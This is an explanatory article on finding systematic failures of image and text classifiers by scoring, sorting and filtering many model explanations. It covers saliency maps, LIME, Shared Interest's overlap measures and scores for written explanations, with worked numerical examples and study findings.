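# Sorting and filtering many model explanations to find systematic failures

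## Why people inspect explanations in bulk

A machine-learning model turns an input, such as a photograph or a review, into a prediction, such as "wolf" or "positive". People cannot read the reasons for a prediction directly from most modern models, so researchers have developed methods for explaining individual predictions. Some explanations mark the parts of the input that mattered most, and others justify the prediction in ordinary sentences. Because each explanation covers a single case, anyone who wants to know whether a model repeatedly goes wrong in the same way has to look across hundreds or thousands of cases. Some interactive tools help with this by attaching a number to each explanation and letting people rank, filter and group the cases by that number, the correct label and the model's prediction.

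### One photograph and one prediction

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, deliberately trained a bad image classifier to tell wolves from huskies. They chose 20 training photographs in which every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. On 60 further photographs, the classifier predicted "wolf" when there was snow, or a light background at the bottom of the picture, and "husky" otherwise, whatever the animal looked like. In one case, it classified a husky on snow as a wolf. The explanation for that prediction is a saliency map, which highlights the regions of the picture that mattered most to the prediction, in this case the snow and not the dog.

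Ribeiro and colleagues showed ten of the classifier's predictions, eight right and two wrong, to 27 graduate students who had taken a machine learning course. Before seeing any explanations, 10 of the 27 trusted the classifier and 12 mentioned snow as something it might be using. Afterwards, 3 trusted it and 25 mentioned snow. The same students answered both times, so a second look at the pictures may account for part of the change. The experimenters had also made sure that the ten pictures included both mistakes, which a student facing ten thousand photographs would first have had to find.

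A saliency map is also incomplete because it shows where in the image a network finds its evidence but not what the network does with that evidence. Rudin (2018) makes this point in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* with a picture of a husky and two maps, one of the evidence for "Siberian husky" and one of the evidence for "transverse flute". The two maps look essentially the same. Likewise, the map in the wolf case cannot settle whether the classifier responded to snow itself or to any pale area near the bottom edge.

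The map for one photograph also does not show how the model handles the next. Van der Linden, Haned and Kanoulas (2019), in *Global Aggregations of Local Explanations for Black Box models*, note that an explanation of one case is, at best, accurate near that case. It is unclear how well the case represents the model's general behaviour, and the explanation may not apply even to a quite similar input.

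### Where the explanations come from

A saliency method, also called a feature attribution method, scores how much each input feature (a pixel, a patch of an image, a word) mattered to a prediction.

Gradient methods measure how sensitive the answer is to each pixel. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) starts from the class score S, the number a network computes for a class such as "wolf" before it converts its scores into probabilities. The method takes the derivative of S with respect to every pixel of the image I, w = ∂S/∂I, drops the signs, and for a colour image keeps the largest value among each pixel's colour channels. A large value means that a small change to that pixel would move the score a lot. The reasoning is that S is roughly linear close to the given image, S(I) ≈ w·I + b, and in a linear function the size of a weight shows how much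 its feature counts. One backward pass through the network yields the whole map. The approximation holds only for small changes, so the map does not show what would happen if someone removed the snow. Raw gradient maps also tend to be noisy. A common remedy is Grad-CAM, which *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) describes. It works on a late layer of the network instead, averaging the gradients in each channel of that layer to get one weight per channel. It then adds up the channels with those weights and keeps only the positive part. The result is a coarse heatmap that software can enlarge to the size of the photograph.

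LIME, the method that Ribeiro and colleagues introduced and used on the husky, needs no access to the inside of the model. It divides the photograph into patches of similar neighbouring pixels, makes many copies with a random selection of patches greyed out in each, and runs the classifier on every copy. Then it fits a simple linear model to the outputs by minimising the sum, over all copies, of π(z)·(f(z) − g(z′))². Here f(z) is the classifier's output for the copy z, g(z′) is the linear model's estimate from a list of which patches are present, and π(z) is a weight that is larger for copies closer to the original. The linear model may use only a few patches, and the weights it gives them are the feature scores. For text, words take the place of patches. Running the classifier so many times is slow. In 2016, explaining one prediction of Google's Inception image network took about ten minutes.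 LIME also can't express some reasons as a list of patches. If a model labels photographs "retro" because they are sepia, no list of patches can show that, because the tint is everywhere.

A vision-language model, which takes an image and a question and answers in text, can write its own explanation. *Believing without Seeing* (He, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two arrangements: the model either writes out a chain of reasoning that leads to its answer, or answers first and then writes a justification. Both produce claims, which can be false, rather than scores for pixels or patches. In one of the paper's examples, the question is what period of the day a photograph reflects. The model wrongly answers "noon", citing a clock on a building and shadows that it says suggest the sun is at its peak. The shadows don't suggest this, and the explanation never mentions the time on the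 clock, which would decide the question. Unlike a heatmap, which can only highlight parts of the picture, a written explanation can describe things that are not there and still read just as smoothly.

### Faults that repeat

An instance is one input to the model with its label and prediction, such as a snowy photograph with the label "husky" and the prediction "wolf". A slice is a subset of the data that someone examines as a group. A person can define a slice with a filter, such as all the huskies on snow, or an algorithm can search for one. *Domino* (2022), which presents such an algorithm, judges these methods by whether the model really does worse on the slices they find and whether the members of a slice belong together. A systematic failure is a fault that recurs across instances sharing a describable property. A classifier that mislabels huskies whenever they stand on snow has a systematic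 failure, while mislabeling one husky because the photograph is blurred is an isolated error.

Many systematic failures come from a spurious correlation, a link between a feature and the label that holds in the training data but has no meaningful connection to the task. Ribeiro and colleagues found one in a standard collection of newsgroup messages, which they had used to train a classifier to separate posts about atheism from posts about Christianity. The word "Posting", which has nothing to do with either topic, appeared in 22 percent of the training examples, and 99 percent of those were in the atheism class.

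An explanation is faithful if it reflects what the model actually relied on. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes faithfulness from plausibility, which is how convincing the explanation is to people. An explanation can have either without the other. Rudin describes a model that predicts rearrest from age and criminal history. Both correlate with race in the data, so a rule that names race could reproduce most of the model's predictions even though the model does not take race as an input. That rule would be an unfaithful explanation of the model. Saliency maps and written justifications can also be unfaithful, and can then misdirect a search for failures.

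A model can also be right for a bad reason. *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) examined an image classifier trained on PASCAL VOC 2007, a widely used set of 9,963 photographs. The classifier recognized horses with excellent accuracy, but the heatmaps highlighted the lower left corner of the picture, where about a fifth of the horse photographs had a tag naming their source. Removing the tag greatly lowered the classifier's score for "horse", and pasting it onto a photograph of a Ferrari changed the answer from "car" to "horse".

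Accuracy, the share of predictions that match the label, could not have exposed this, because the test photographs came from the same collection and carried the same tags. The worse model can even have higher accuracy. The newsgroup classifier that used words like "Posting" scored 94.0 percent on held-out messages, while a version trained after people had removed many such words scored 88.6 percent. On separately gathered web pages about the same two subjects, the first scored 57.3 percent and the second scored 69.0 percent.

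The same thing happens in medicine, where more is at stake. In *Shared Interest*, Boggust, Hoover and colleagues (2022) showed a dermatologist a model that classified skin lesions as malignant or benign. Some of its correct "benign" answers relied on image artifacts outside the lesion. These artifacts occurred only with benign lesions in that dataset, but in a clinic they could appear beside a malignant one.

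A search for systematic failures has to include correct predictions as well as errors. Reading only the errors may not reveal their cause. Ribeiro and colleagues mention an earlier study in which people looked through many errors on the newsgroup data without noticing what was wrong with the data.

### The scale problem

Every example so far depends on somebody having looked at the right instance. Lapuschkin and colleagues say that having experts read individual heatmaps is laborious and costly, and does not scale well. They inspected heatmaps by hand for all 20 classes in the collection and still missed a second fault, in which a neural network recognised aeroplanes partly by the plain blue padding at the edges of the image. They found it only when they used software to group the heatmaps.

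Analysts usually read a few explanations and generalise from them. Boggust and colleagues argue that because saliency methods treat one instance at a time, analysts must either go through every instance, which is often infeasible, or choose a subset ad hoc, which invites cherry-picking. One researcher they worked with had originally checked a saliency method by skimming a large, unsorted file of beer reviews. The researcher noticed patterns but found them hard to keep track of, and had never spotted that some of the human annotations were incomplete. In language processing, Wu, Ribeiro and colleagues (2019) warn in *Errudite* that sorting a small sample of errors by hand can lead to biased and incomplete conclusions. They recommend analysing a large set of instances that includes both positive and negative examples.

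Random sampling prevents cherry-picking, but a small sample can easily miss a rare fault. If a fault affects one instance in a hundred, a random sample of fifty will contain no example of it about 60 percent of the time. The sample will contain two or more examples, the minimum needed to suspect a pattern, only about 9 percent of the time. Ribeiro and colleagues assumed that a person will look at only a fixed number of explanations, and wrote an algorithm to choose instances that together cover the most important features. In their experiments, people chose the better of two classifiers more reliably with those instances than with random ones. However, the algorithm favours what is common across the data, so it may still miss a rare fault.

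People who work with language models describe similar habits. Reif, Yang and colleagues (2026) interviewed 13 researchers for *Beyond One Output*. The researchers often sampled five to ten outputs to get a feel for a model's behaviour and found longer lists overwhelming. Van der Maden, Sadek and colleagues (2026) interviewed 19 product practitioners for *Results-Actionability Gap*, 12 of whom began with informal "vibe checks". Both studies concern model outputs in general, not explanations.

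The closest evidence on explanations comes from *ExCritique* (2026), for which Hossain, Mudireddy and Hoque interviewed nine people before designing a tool for examining written explanations from vision-language models. Five were research scientists at large technology companies, two were doctoral students and two were professors. All nine said that automated judges and metrics, meaning software that grades a model's text, are becoming a popular way to assess explanations and similar output. Those in industry almost always used them by default, because the work moves fast and human annotation is often not feasible. The academics were more willing to collect human judgements, and one described annotating a small subset and comparing it with the automated scores for the rest.

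The interviewees sampled because they lacked time. One said that "we do not inspect every example" and called the usual sampling "not very satisfactory". When asked what a better tool should offer, another wanted to see the distribution of results first and then examples drawn from it. A third, imagining a million explanations, also wanted to see how the scores were spread. The interviewees did not automatically trust the scores. One said the most important issue was making sense of a score and wanted the system to show how it had produced it. Another trusted a score when it agreed with their own judgement.

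Nine interviews are too few to show how common any of this is, and three of the interviewees had never evaluated explanations directly. They spoke from related work, such as judging translations or summaries. But the complaint about sampling matches what a researcher working with saliency maps told Boggust and colleagues four years earlier.

### The order of the work

With the wolf classifier and ten thousand photographs, an analyst might first score every explanation, for instance by the share of highlighted pixels that lie inside a box someone has drawn around the animal. The analyst might then narrow the collection, perhaps to photographs where the classifier correctly answered "wolf" but almost none of the highlighted pixels lie on the wolf. If nobody has drawn boxes, software can group similar explanations, so that the maps that highlight snow end up together.

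The analyst next checks the explanations themselves, because a map can highlight snow that the classifier did not use. After this check, the analyst can state a specific suspicion, for example that the classifier does worse on wolves without snow. To test it, they collect new photographs of wolves on grass or bare rock and compare the classifier's accuracy on them with its accuracy on wolves in general.

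## Giving each explanation a score

To sort ten thousand saliency maps, software first has to reduce each map to a number. One way is to compare the map with what a person marked as relevant in the same input. Shared Interest, a method by Boggust and colleagues, does this by computing three scores from two sets of features. The salient set, S, contains the features that a saliency method identifies as important to the prediction. The annotated set, G, contains the features that a person marked, such as the pixels inside a box around a dog or the words in a beer review that describe the smell.

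### Three measures of overlap

In the formulas below, |G| is the number of features in G, G∩S contains the features in both G and S, and G∪S contains the features in at least one of them.

- IoU (intersection over union) = |G∩S| / |G∪S|
- Ground Truth Coverage = |G∩S| / |G|
- Saliency Coverage = |G∩S| / |S|

All three scores range from 0 to 1. Suppose somebody has marked 400 pixels as wolf, the saliency map highlights 200 pixels, and 150 pixels are in both sets. The union has 400 + 200 − 150 = 450 pixels, so IoU is 150/450, or 0.33. Ground Truth Coverage is 150/400, or 0.375, and Saliency Coverage is 150/200, or 0.75. Most of the highlighted pixels are on the wolf, but they cover less than half of it. In standard machine learning terms, Ground Truth Coverage is recall and Saliency Coverage is precision.

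If the sets overlap, IoU can be calculated from the other two scores using 1/IoU = 1/(Ground Truth Coverage) + 1/(Saliency Coverage) − 1, which in the example gives 2.67 + 1.33 − 1 = 3. IoU is useful as a single strict measure of agreement, but it doesn't distinguish between kinds of mismatch. A map that covers exactly half of a dog and nothing else has an IoU of 0.5, as does a map that covers the whole dog and an equal area of lawn. The other two scores distinguish these maps, because the first has a Saliency Coverage of 1 and a Ground Truth Coverage of 0.5, and the second has the reverse.

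When all three scores are zero, the two sets do not overlap, which often means the background mattered to the prediction. Boggust and colleagues give examples from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. In one, the model correctly answered "electric locomotive", and the salient pixels were on the surrounding train tracks. In another, it wrongly answered "arctic fox", apparently because of snow.

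A high IoU means that the model relied on roughly what the person marked, though its answer can still be wrong. In one photograph labeled "snowplow", a truck is clearing snow, but the model predicted "pickup". High Ground Truth Coverage means that nearly all of the marked object is salient, but much of the rest of the image may be too. The model correctly predicted "cab" using both the cab and the street, and wrongly predicted "laptop" using a keyboard and a person's lap. High Saliency Coverage means that almost everything salient lies on the object, but it may cover only a small part of it. A dog's face can be enough for a correct answer, but the model wrongly predicted "dalmatian" from a small region of black and white spots.

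Correct and incorrect predictions can therefore have the same score, so Boggust and colleagues use both the scores and whether the prediction was correct to define eight cases of model behaviour.

### Cutting a heatmap into a set

Most saliency methods give every feature a continuous value, so someone has to choose a cutoff for which features belong in S. Boggust and colleagues use different rules for different methods. For LIME, they keep the five image patches with the largest positive effect on the prediction. For gradient maps, they keep the pixels whose value is more than one standard deviation above the map's mean, so the size of S can vary between images. For beer reviews, they add words in order of importance until the model makes its original prediction with 85 percent confidence from those words alone. The last rule ties S to the model's behaviour, but it requires running the model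 again after adding each word.

A stricter cut leaves fewer salient features. If the most salient features tend to lie on the object, this raises Saliency Coverage and lowers the other two scores. It can also change the order of the cases. Take two photographs of 1,000 pixels each, A with an object of 100 pixels and B with an object of 400, and keep either the top 100 or the top 400 pixels of each saliency map:

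| | Top 100 pixels | Top 400 pixels |
|---|---|---|
| A: salient pixels on the object | 60 | 95 |
| A: IoU | 60/140 = 0.43 | 95/405 = 0.23 |
| B: salient pixels on the object | 90 | 300 |
| B: IoU | 90/410 = 0.22 | 300/500 = 0.60 |

An analyst who opens the explanation with the lowest IoU first would start with B under the strict cut and with A under the loose one, even though the model and the maps are the same. This is partly because B has only 100 salient pixels and its object covers 400, so its IoU cannot exceed 0.25 however good the map is.

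An individual image's place in the ranking may change with the cutting rule, even though Boggust and colleagues find the same kinds of cases under many rules and describe Shared Interest as robust to the choice. They advise comparing scores only within one saliency method and one cutting rule, and choosing what counts as "high" or "low" from the distribution of scores. They recommend fixed-size cuts only where the annotations are of similar size, as in standardised medical images. Grad-CAM, which produces connected regions, often scores higher than saliency methods that produce scattered pixels.

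*Restricting the Flow* (2020), which compares saliency methods, removes the ceiling by making S and G the same size. If the box contains n pixels, the score is the share of the n most salient pixels that fall inside it. Ground Truth Coverage and Saliency Coverage are then equal.

The score can also be computed without the cut. The Energy Game, a measure in *Robust Models Are More Interpretable Because Attributions Look Normal* (2021), is the share of the attribution that lies inside the box, so strongly highlighted pixels count for more than faint ones. But *Restricting the Flow* reports that sums of this kind are fragile. On ResNet-50, a widely used image network, plain gradient maps ranked best simply because a few pixels with extreme values dominated the total.

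### What a random map would score

Saliency Coverage has a further problem, which a short calculation shows. Let g be the annotated share of the image, that is, |G| divided by the number of pixels N. Suppose that the saliency map is worthless and S is just k pixels picked at random. Each of them lands in G with probability g, so the expected number of shared pixels is kg, and the expected Saliency Coverage is kg/k = g. A random map scores 0.1 if the object fills a tenth of the picture and 0.6 if it fills 60 percent. (Expected Ground Truth Coverage is kg/|G| = k/N, which depends on the size of the salient set and not on the object.)

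Some objects fill much more of an image than others. According to *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014), the object fills 35.8 percent of the image in the average ImageNet category, and more than half in categories such as T-shirts and manhole covers. In PASCAL VOC, the collection with the tagged horse photographs, a bottle fills 7.3 percent of the image on average and a cat 46.8 percent. Sorting random maps for PASCAL VOC by Saliency Coverage would tend to put bottles at the low end and cats at the high end, making it look as though the model understood cats better.

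Real maps are rarely pure noise, but partial noise has the same effect. Suppose a share q of the salient pixels lies on the object and the rest are scattered at random across the image. Expected Saliency Coverage is then q + (1 − q)g, where g is the share of the image the object covers. With q at 0.5, a typical bottle scores 0.54 and a typical cat 0.73, though the maps are equally good.

A simple correction is to subtract the chance level and rescale:

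corrected Saliency Coverage = (Saliency Coverage − g) / (1 − g)

The corrected score is 0 on average for a random map, 1 when every salient pixel is on the object, and negative when fewer salient pixels are on the object than expected by chance. In the bottle and cat example, both score 0.5. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of how much two annotators agree beyond chance, has the same form. For the wolf with a Saliency Coverage of 0.75, the corrected score is 0.58 if the wolf's 400 pixels are in a 1,000-pixel picture, and 0.74 if they are in a 10,000-pixel picture.

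*Analyzing Classifiers* (2015) uses a different measure that also accounts for the size of the box. It divides the average relevance of pixels outside the box by the average relevance of pixels inside it. Evenly spread relevance gives a ratio of 1 whatever the size of the box, and a high ratio means the classifier relied heavily on context.

The correction works poorly when the object nearly fills the frame. With g at 0.9, a change of 0.05 in Saliency Coverage moves the corrected score by 0.5. The correction also assumes that a random map is equally likely to highlight any pixel. If objects and highlights both tend to be near the centre of photographs, the true chance level is higher than g, and scoring each map against the boxes of other images would give a better estimate.

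### Scores for written explanations

A written justification has no salient pixels to compare with a bounding box, so it has to be scored on its claims. He and colleagues define two such scores for vision-language models. ExCritique, the tool Hossain and colleagues built after their interviews, uses both and adds a third, with other models doing most of the scoring.

Visual Fidelity measures whether the things that an explanation mentions are in the picture. A language model turns the explanation into yes-or-no questions, worded so that "yes" confirms a detail. A second model looks at the image and answers them. The score is the share of "yes" answers:

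Visual Fidelity = (number of questions answered "yes") / (number of questions)

The explanation from the last section that wrongly places a photograph at noon scores 0.50. Visual Fidelity compares the text with the image. Despite its name, it does not measure whether the explanation is faithful to the model.

Contrastiveness measures how far the explanation favours the chosen answer over the alternatives. Software first masks every mention of the possible answers in the explanation, so that merely repeating the answer earns nothing. It then turns the question and each possible answer into a statement, such as "the photo was taken at noon". An entailment model, which estimates whether one text follows from another, gives each statement a probability p. If a₀ is the answer that the model chose, then

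Contrastiveness = p(a₀) / (sum of p(a) over all possible answers a)

In the noon example, p is 0.98 for noon, 0.72 for afternoon and 0.01 for morning, so the score is 0.98/1.71, or 0.57. Without the time on the clock, the explanation supports afternoon almost as well as noon. An older score that measures only how well an explanation supports the model's own answer gives this one 0.98.

Because Contrastiveness is a ratio, it can also be high when the explanation gives little support to any answer. For example, probabilities of 0.04 for the chosen answer and 0.01 for all the others combined give a score of 0.8. When a question comes without a list of answers, He and colleagues have a language model invent plausible wrong ones, so the score depends partly on how good those are.

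Both scores start from what the explanation mentions, and neither directly checks the image for things that it left out. Hossain and colleagues added Concept Attribution for this reason. A model looks at the image, the question and the answer options and lists up to seven visible facts that help to answer the question, each in a short phrase. Then it checks whether the explanation expresses each one, accepting paraphrases but not contradictions:

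Concept Attribution = (number of listed concepts that the explanation mentions) / (number of listed concepts)

These scores roughly parallel those for saliency maps. Visual Fidelity resembles Saliency Coverage, since both measure how much of the explanation's content is valid. Concept Attribution resembles Ground Truth Coverage, since both measure how much of the relevant material the explanation includes. The saliency scores rely on a person to determine what is relevant, while these rely on a model.

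The three scores can differ sharply for the same explanation. In one of Hossain and colleagues' examples, a model describes the relationship between a cow and a sheep as "symbiotic" when the correct answer is "competitive". Concept Attribution is 1.00 because the explanation mentions both animals. Visual Fidelity is 0.33 because most of its claims about how the animals relate cannot be confirmed from the picture. Contrastiveness is 0.48 because the entailment model gives 0.915 to "symbiotic" and 0.995 to "competitive". Sorting by Concept Attribution alone would place this explanation among the best.

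He and colleagues reduced each of their two scores to high or low and compared them with the judgments of two expert annotators. Agreement between the scores and the annotators, measured by kappa, was about 0.5 for Visual Fidelity and 0.4 for Contrastiveness. The two annotators agreed with each other at 0.68 and 0.46. The Contrastiveness score therefore matched the annotators nearly as well as they matched each other, though their own agreement was only moderate.

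They also tested whether the scores are higher when the model's answer is right, using three models and 500 questions from each of three datasets. On A-OKVQA, a set of multiple-choice questions about images, Contrastiveness averaged 0.26 higher for right answers than for wrong ones. On VizWiz, a set of questions that blind and low-vision people asked about their own photographs, there was no difference on average, partly because the answer key counted some valid answers as wrong. When an annotator checked 20 of GPT-4o's supposedly wrong VizWiz answers with high Visual Fidelity, 12 were valid. Multiplying the two scores separated right from wrong answers better than either score did alone. The product is less useful for finding the cause of a fault, though, because a low value doesn't show whether the explanation invented something or failed to rule out an alternative.

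### Scores from experts' criteria

In specialised work, an explanation can describe the input correctly and support the answer but still rely on things no expert would consider. *T-FIX* (Havaldar, You and colleagues, 2026) scores how closely a written explanation follows expert reasoning in seven tasks from cosmology, psychology and medicine. One task is to predict whether a patient will soon develop sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection.

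The experts do not mark individual cases. For each task, a language model searches the literature and drafts a list of criteria, which experts then correct and extend. One criterion for sepsis is that an age over 65 increases the risk. Another language model then scores each explanation:

1. It splits the explanation into separate claims.
2. It discards claims that the input does not support or that do not help to explain the prediction, and groups the rest by the criterion they relate to. A claim can belong to several groups.
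3. It labels how well each group matches its criterion: complete (1), partial (0.5) or none (0).
4. Each claim takes the highest value among its groups. Discarded claims and claims that fit no criterion get 0.

The score of the explanation is the average over all n claims:

expert alignment = (1/n) × (sum of the values of the claims)

Citing an age of 72 as a reason that a patient is at risk counts as complete, and so does citing an age of 37 as a reason that a patient is not at risk, because a doctor would use age the same way. Citing an age of 64 as a reason for risk may count only as partial. Suppose an explanation cites an age of 72 (1 point), a high temperature and a fast pulse that together partly match a criterion (0.5 each), and the patient's anxious manner (0). Its score is the average of the four, 2/4 or 0.5.

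Irrelevant claims lower this average, but leaving out relevant ones does not, so an explanation that gives only the patient's age could score 1. Havaldar and colleagues note that a good explanation usually draws on only three to five criteria, so they measure breadth across a whole dataset rather than for each explanation. Sorting by their score will put explanations with irrelevant reasons at the bottom, but may also put ones with very little content at the top.

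With simple prompts, the six models' average expert alignment scores ranged from 0.87 to 0.92 for recognising emotions in online comments, and from 0.36 to 0.56 for sepsis. Most of the correlations between these scores and accuracy were small or statistically insignificant. Sorting by expert alignment is therefore a poor way to find wrong answers, but it is useful for finding answers, right or wrong, whose stated reasons would puzzle an expert.

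To check the scoring, six machine-learning doctoral students reviewed 35 explanations. They had co-written the paper and been trained by the experts. They rated the accuracy of the final step at 0.92, but their agreement with each other had a kappa of only about 0.4. The experts reviewed 10 to 20 claims for each dataset and agreed with most of the labels. For example, the software gave full marks to a claim that fading light at all wavelengths points to a Type Ia supernova, but the experts thought it deserved half because many short-lived events in the sky fade like that.

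### The cost and meaning of annotations

Shared Interest needs a marked region for every case it scores. Boggust and colleagues acknowledge that real-world data rarely come with such annotations, because collecting them takes time and effort. For ImageNet, one person drew a box around one object, a second checked that the box was tight, and a third checked that no object lacked a box. In a test on ten categories, 99.2 percent of the boxes were accurate. But drawing a box takes much longer than answering a multiple-choice question, and only about 40 percent of the training images have boxes. Boggust and colleagues had to leave images without boxes out of their ImageNet analysis, and a search of this kind would miss any fault that occurs only in such images.

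They argue that understanding a model is worth the effort of annotation, and that the amount of annotation can vary with the stakes. A team about to deploy a model for a critical task might annotate everything, while a researcher with a general question might mark only a few images. For the second case, they built an interface in which a person brushes over part of a photograph. The software then computes a saliency map for each of the 1,000 ImageNet classes and lists the classes whose maps best match the marked region. Marking a person's hat returned "sombrero", "cowboy hat" and "bonnet". ImageNet has no class for hands, but marking one returned "cleaver", "notebook" and "space bar", so the model may rely on hands to recognise those objects.

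Even a perfect box records only where the object is, not how a person recognises it. Somebody may need only the face to recognise a dog, so a map that covers just the face gets a low Ground Truth Coverage even though people do the same. Somebody may need the rink or the players to recognise a small black disc as a hockey puck, but a model that uses the rink gets a low Saliency Coverage. Boggust and colleagues raise this objection themselves and reply that the scores will become more precise as researchers learn more about human decisions and collect richer annotations.

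Even with that reply, the criticism still holds for the annotations people have now. IoU measures agreement with an outline, so a high score does not establish agreement with human reasoning. An outline is still useful for finding suspicious cases, as long as somebody then looks at them. In the skin lesion study, a dermatologist looked at images where the model had used both the lesion and the skin around it. These cases could have looked like a fault, but the dermatologist found them especially interesting because cancerous cells can extend beyond a lesion's visible edge. Boxes also cause the opposite error, by counting background as part of the object. *Analyzing Classifiers* gives the example of an aeroplane taking off, whose slanted shape leaves much of its box filled with sky. Similarly, snow between a wolf's legs would count as wolf.

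### Averages and sorted lists

Averaging the scores of each model's explanations lets us compare whole models. *Explanation Alignment* (Bang, Boggust and Satyanarayan, 2024) does this for nearly 200 image classifiers. It defines a model's explanation alignment as (1/N) × (A₁ + … + A_N), where Aᵢ is the score of instance i and N is the number of instances. The score is either IoU or the Pointing Game, which is 1 if the most salient pixel lies in the annotated region and 0 otherwise.

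Averaging a score over many explanations can reveal a fault that accuracy does not. In one experiment, Bang and colleagues added a coloured square to the corner of images of handwritten digits. They trained one network on images where the colour matched the digit and another on images where the colour was random. Both were at least 98 percent accurate on test images with matching colours. But the most salient pixel lay on the digit in 70 percent of images for the network trained on random colours, and in only 5 percent for the network trained on matching colours, which had learned to use the colour.

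They then trained two classifiers to recognise smiles in photographs of faces. In the training data for one, smiling was associated with black hair and not with blond hair. They didn't need to annotate new images because they could derive a mouth region from the positions of the mouth corners, which the dataset already recorded. On test photographs with a similar bias, the biased classifier was 94 percent accurate and the other was 92 percent accurate. The most salient pixel was never on the mouth for the biased classifier, but it was on the mouth in 26 percent of photographs for the other.

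The averages show that something is wrong with the first classifier, but it took individual maps to show that its explanations often covered hair or eyebrows. The 26 percent is also hard to interpret on its own, because a low average can come from a bad model or from an annotation that allows only one of several good reasons. Some maps highlight cheeks and eyes, which also change when a person smiles. When Bang and colleagues trained three classifiers on the balanced data, all were 92 to 93 percent accurate, yet the most salient pixel was on the mouth in 84 percent of images for one, 39 percent for another and almost none for the third, which relied more on the nose.

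Models' average scores can be compared only if they come from the same saliency method, and sometimes not even then, because gradient maps look different for different types of network. Across 195 ImageNet classifiers, average IoU ranged from 0 to 0.2 with gradient maps. With Grad-CAM, which could be applied to 150 of the models, it ranged from 0.1 to 0.6. IoU and the Pointing Game ranked the models similarly, with a rank correlation of 0.90. Some models had high accuracy but low alignment, and others had the reverse.

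The main drawback of using an average to find systematic failures is that very different collections of scores can have the same average. Imagine two classifiers and 1,000 photographs of wolves. The first has a Saliency Coverage of 0.80 on every photograph. The second scores 0.85 on 940 of them and 0 on the other 60, which also averages 0.80. Sorting the second classifier's scores from lowest to highest puts those 60 photographs first, so an analyst can see whether they all have snow in them.

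Bang and colleagues point out that averaging over many decisions makes up for occasional bad saliency maps. Sorting, however, makes such errors more prominent, because a misplaced box or a noisy map can produce an extreme score, and people look at the extremes first.

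## Sorting and filtering by score, label and prediction

Right and wrong answers can have the same explanation score, so interfaces for searching many explanations let people combine the score with the correct label and the model's prediction. People can sort by one of these, filter on several at once, or choose a ready-made combination.

### The eight Shared Interest cases

Boggust and colleagues found eight such combinations by sorting and exploring instances from several image and text models. They kept the patterns that recurred when they added new datasets and models. Each combination pairs one of four score patterns with a right or wrong answer from the model. The examples below are ImageNet photographs with LIME explanations. Some of the next steps are the researchers' suggestions, and others are simple checks that follow from the definitions.

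| Case | Answer | Scores | Example | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human aligned | Right | High IoU | Almost the whole box around a trailer truck is salient | Read a few to confirm, then move on |
| Sufficient subset | Right | High Saliency Coverage, low Ground Truth Coverage | The model recognises a tractor mainly by its tyre | Check whether other vehicles with such tyres also get the answer "tractor" |
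| Sufficient context | Right | Low IoU | The model answers "snowmobile" because of a helmet | Find snowmobiles without helmets, and helmets without snowmobiles |
| Context dependent | Right | High Ground Truth Coverage, low Saliency Coverage | The model uses both a streetcar and the tracks | Find streetcars whose tracks are out of view |
| Confuser | Wrong | High IoU | The label is "moped" and the answer is "motor scooter" | Check the label |
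| Insufficient subset | Wrong | High Saliency Coverage, low Ground Truth Coverage | The label is "shopping cart", but the model uses the faces of two dogs in the cart and answers "whippet" | See which small parts dominate in similar errors |
| Distractor | Wrong | Low IoU | The label is "moped", but the model answers "church" because of a building behind it | Check whether the picture needs a second label |
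| Context confusion | Wrong | High Ground Truth Coverage, low Saliency Coverage | A field beside a trailer truck leads to the answer "harvester" | Look at other trucks beside fields |

Several of the wrong answers reflect problems with the data more than with the model. Mopeds and motor scooters are hard to tell apart, and the picture with the church shows two things that have ImageNet classes but has only one label. Boggust and colleagues point out that both are known problems with ImageNet. The dogs in the shopping cart are a similar case, and their faces count as annotated features only because they lie inside the box around the cart.

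IoU cannot exceed Ground Truth Coverage or Saliency Coverage, so the tractor, with its low Ground Truth Coverage, also has a low IoU. A filter for correct predictions with low IoU would return both the tractor and the snowmobile. An analyst can keep only the cases where the salient pixels lie mostly outside the object by requiring both Ground Truth Coverage and Saliency Coverage to be low.

If the model predicts a number instead of a class, someone also has to decide how close a prediction must be to count as correct. Boggust and colleagues studied a model that reads beer reviews and predicts the reviewer's rating of one aspect, such as aroma, on a scale from 0 to 1. They counted a prediction as correct if it was within 0.05 of the reviewer's rating.

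### Right answers for reasons outside the annotation

Sufficient context instances deserve particular attention because they count as correct predictions in the accuracy score. Filtering for them returned the skin lesion images with artifacts outside the lesion.

Text models have the same fault. In one beer review, the model correctly predicted the aroma rating partly from the word "zilch", which the reviewer wrote about the taste. Ratings for different aspects tend to rise and fall together, so a model can often guess one from comments about another, but it would fail on a beer that smells good and tastes bad.

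An instance can also be in this group for harmless reasons. Tracks are reasonable evidence for a locomotive, even though they are outside its box. The annotation may be incomplete, as it was for some of the beer reviews, or the saliency map may be wrong. An analyst should therefore treat the group as a list of possible failures and look for something that many of them share, such as a helmet or a kind of artifact.

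Some right answers with bad reasons fall outside this group. In some of the beer reviews, the model correctly predicted the appearance rating from the single word "beautiful". These reviews counted as sufficient subset because the word was inside the annotated sentence. But "beautiful" is general praise, and the researcher who studied the reviews did not think it should be enough to separate appearance from the other aspects.

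### Where to put the cut-offs

Boggust and colleagues choose the cut-offs between "high" and "low" from the distribution of scores, because no fixed value works for every saliency method. With gradient maps, for instance, a cut-off of 0.2 would count the average IoU as low for every classifier Bang and colleagues tested, including the good ones.

One rule is to call the bottom quarter of scores low and the top quarter high. This adapts to any saliency method, but it always labels a quarter of the instances as low, however good the model is, so the size of that group doesn't measure how common the fault is. The rule also leaves the middle half of the instances outside the cases defined by IoU.

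A natural break in the distribution, such as a gap after a cluster of scores at zero, makes a better cut-off. If there isn't one, an analyst can sort by score and read upwards from the lowest until the explanations stop looking suspicious. This takes longer, but it bases the cut-off on the explanations themselves. However the cut-off is chosen, the analyst can test how much a pattern depends on it by moving it slightly and checking whether the pattern remains.

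### The Shared Interest prototype

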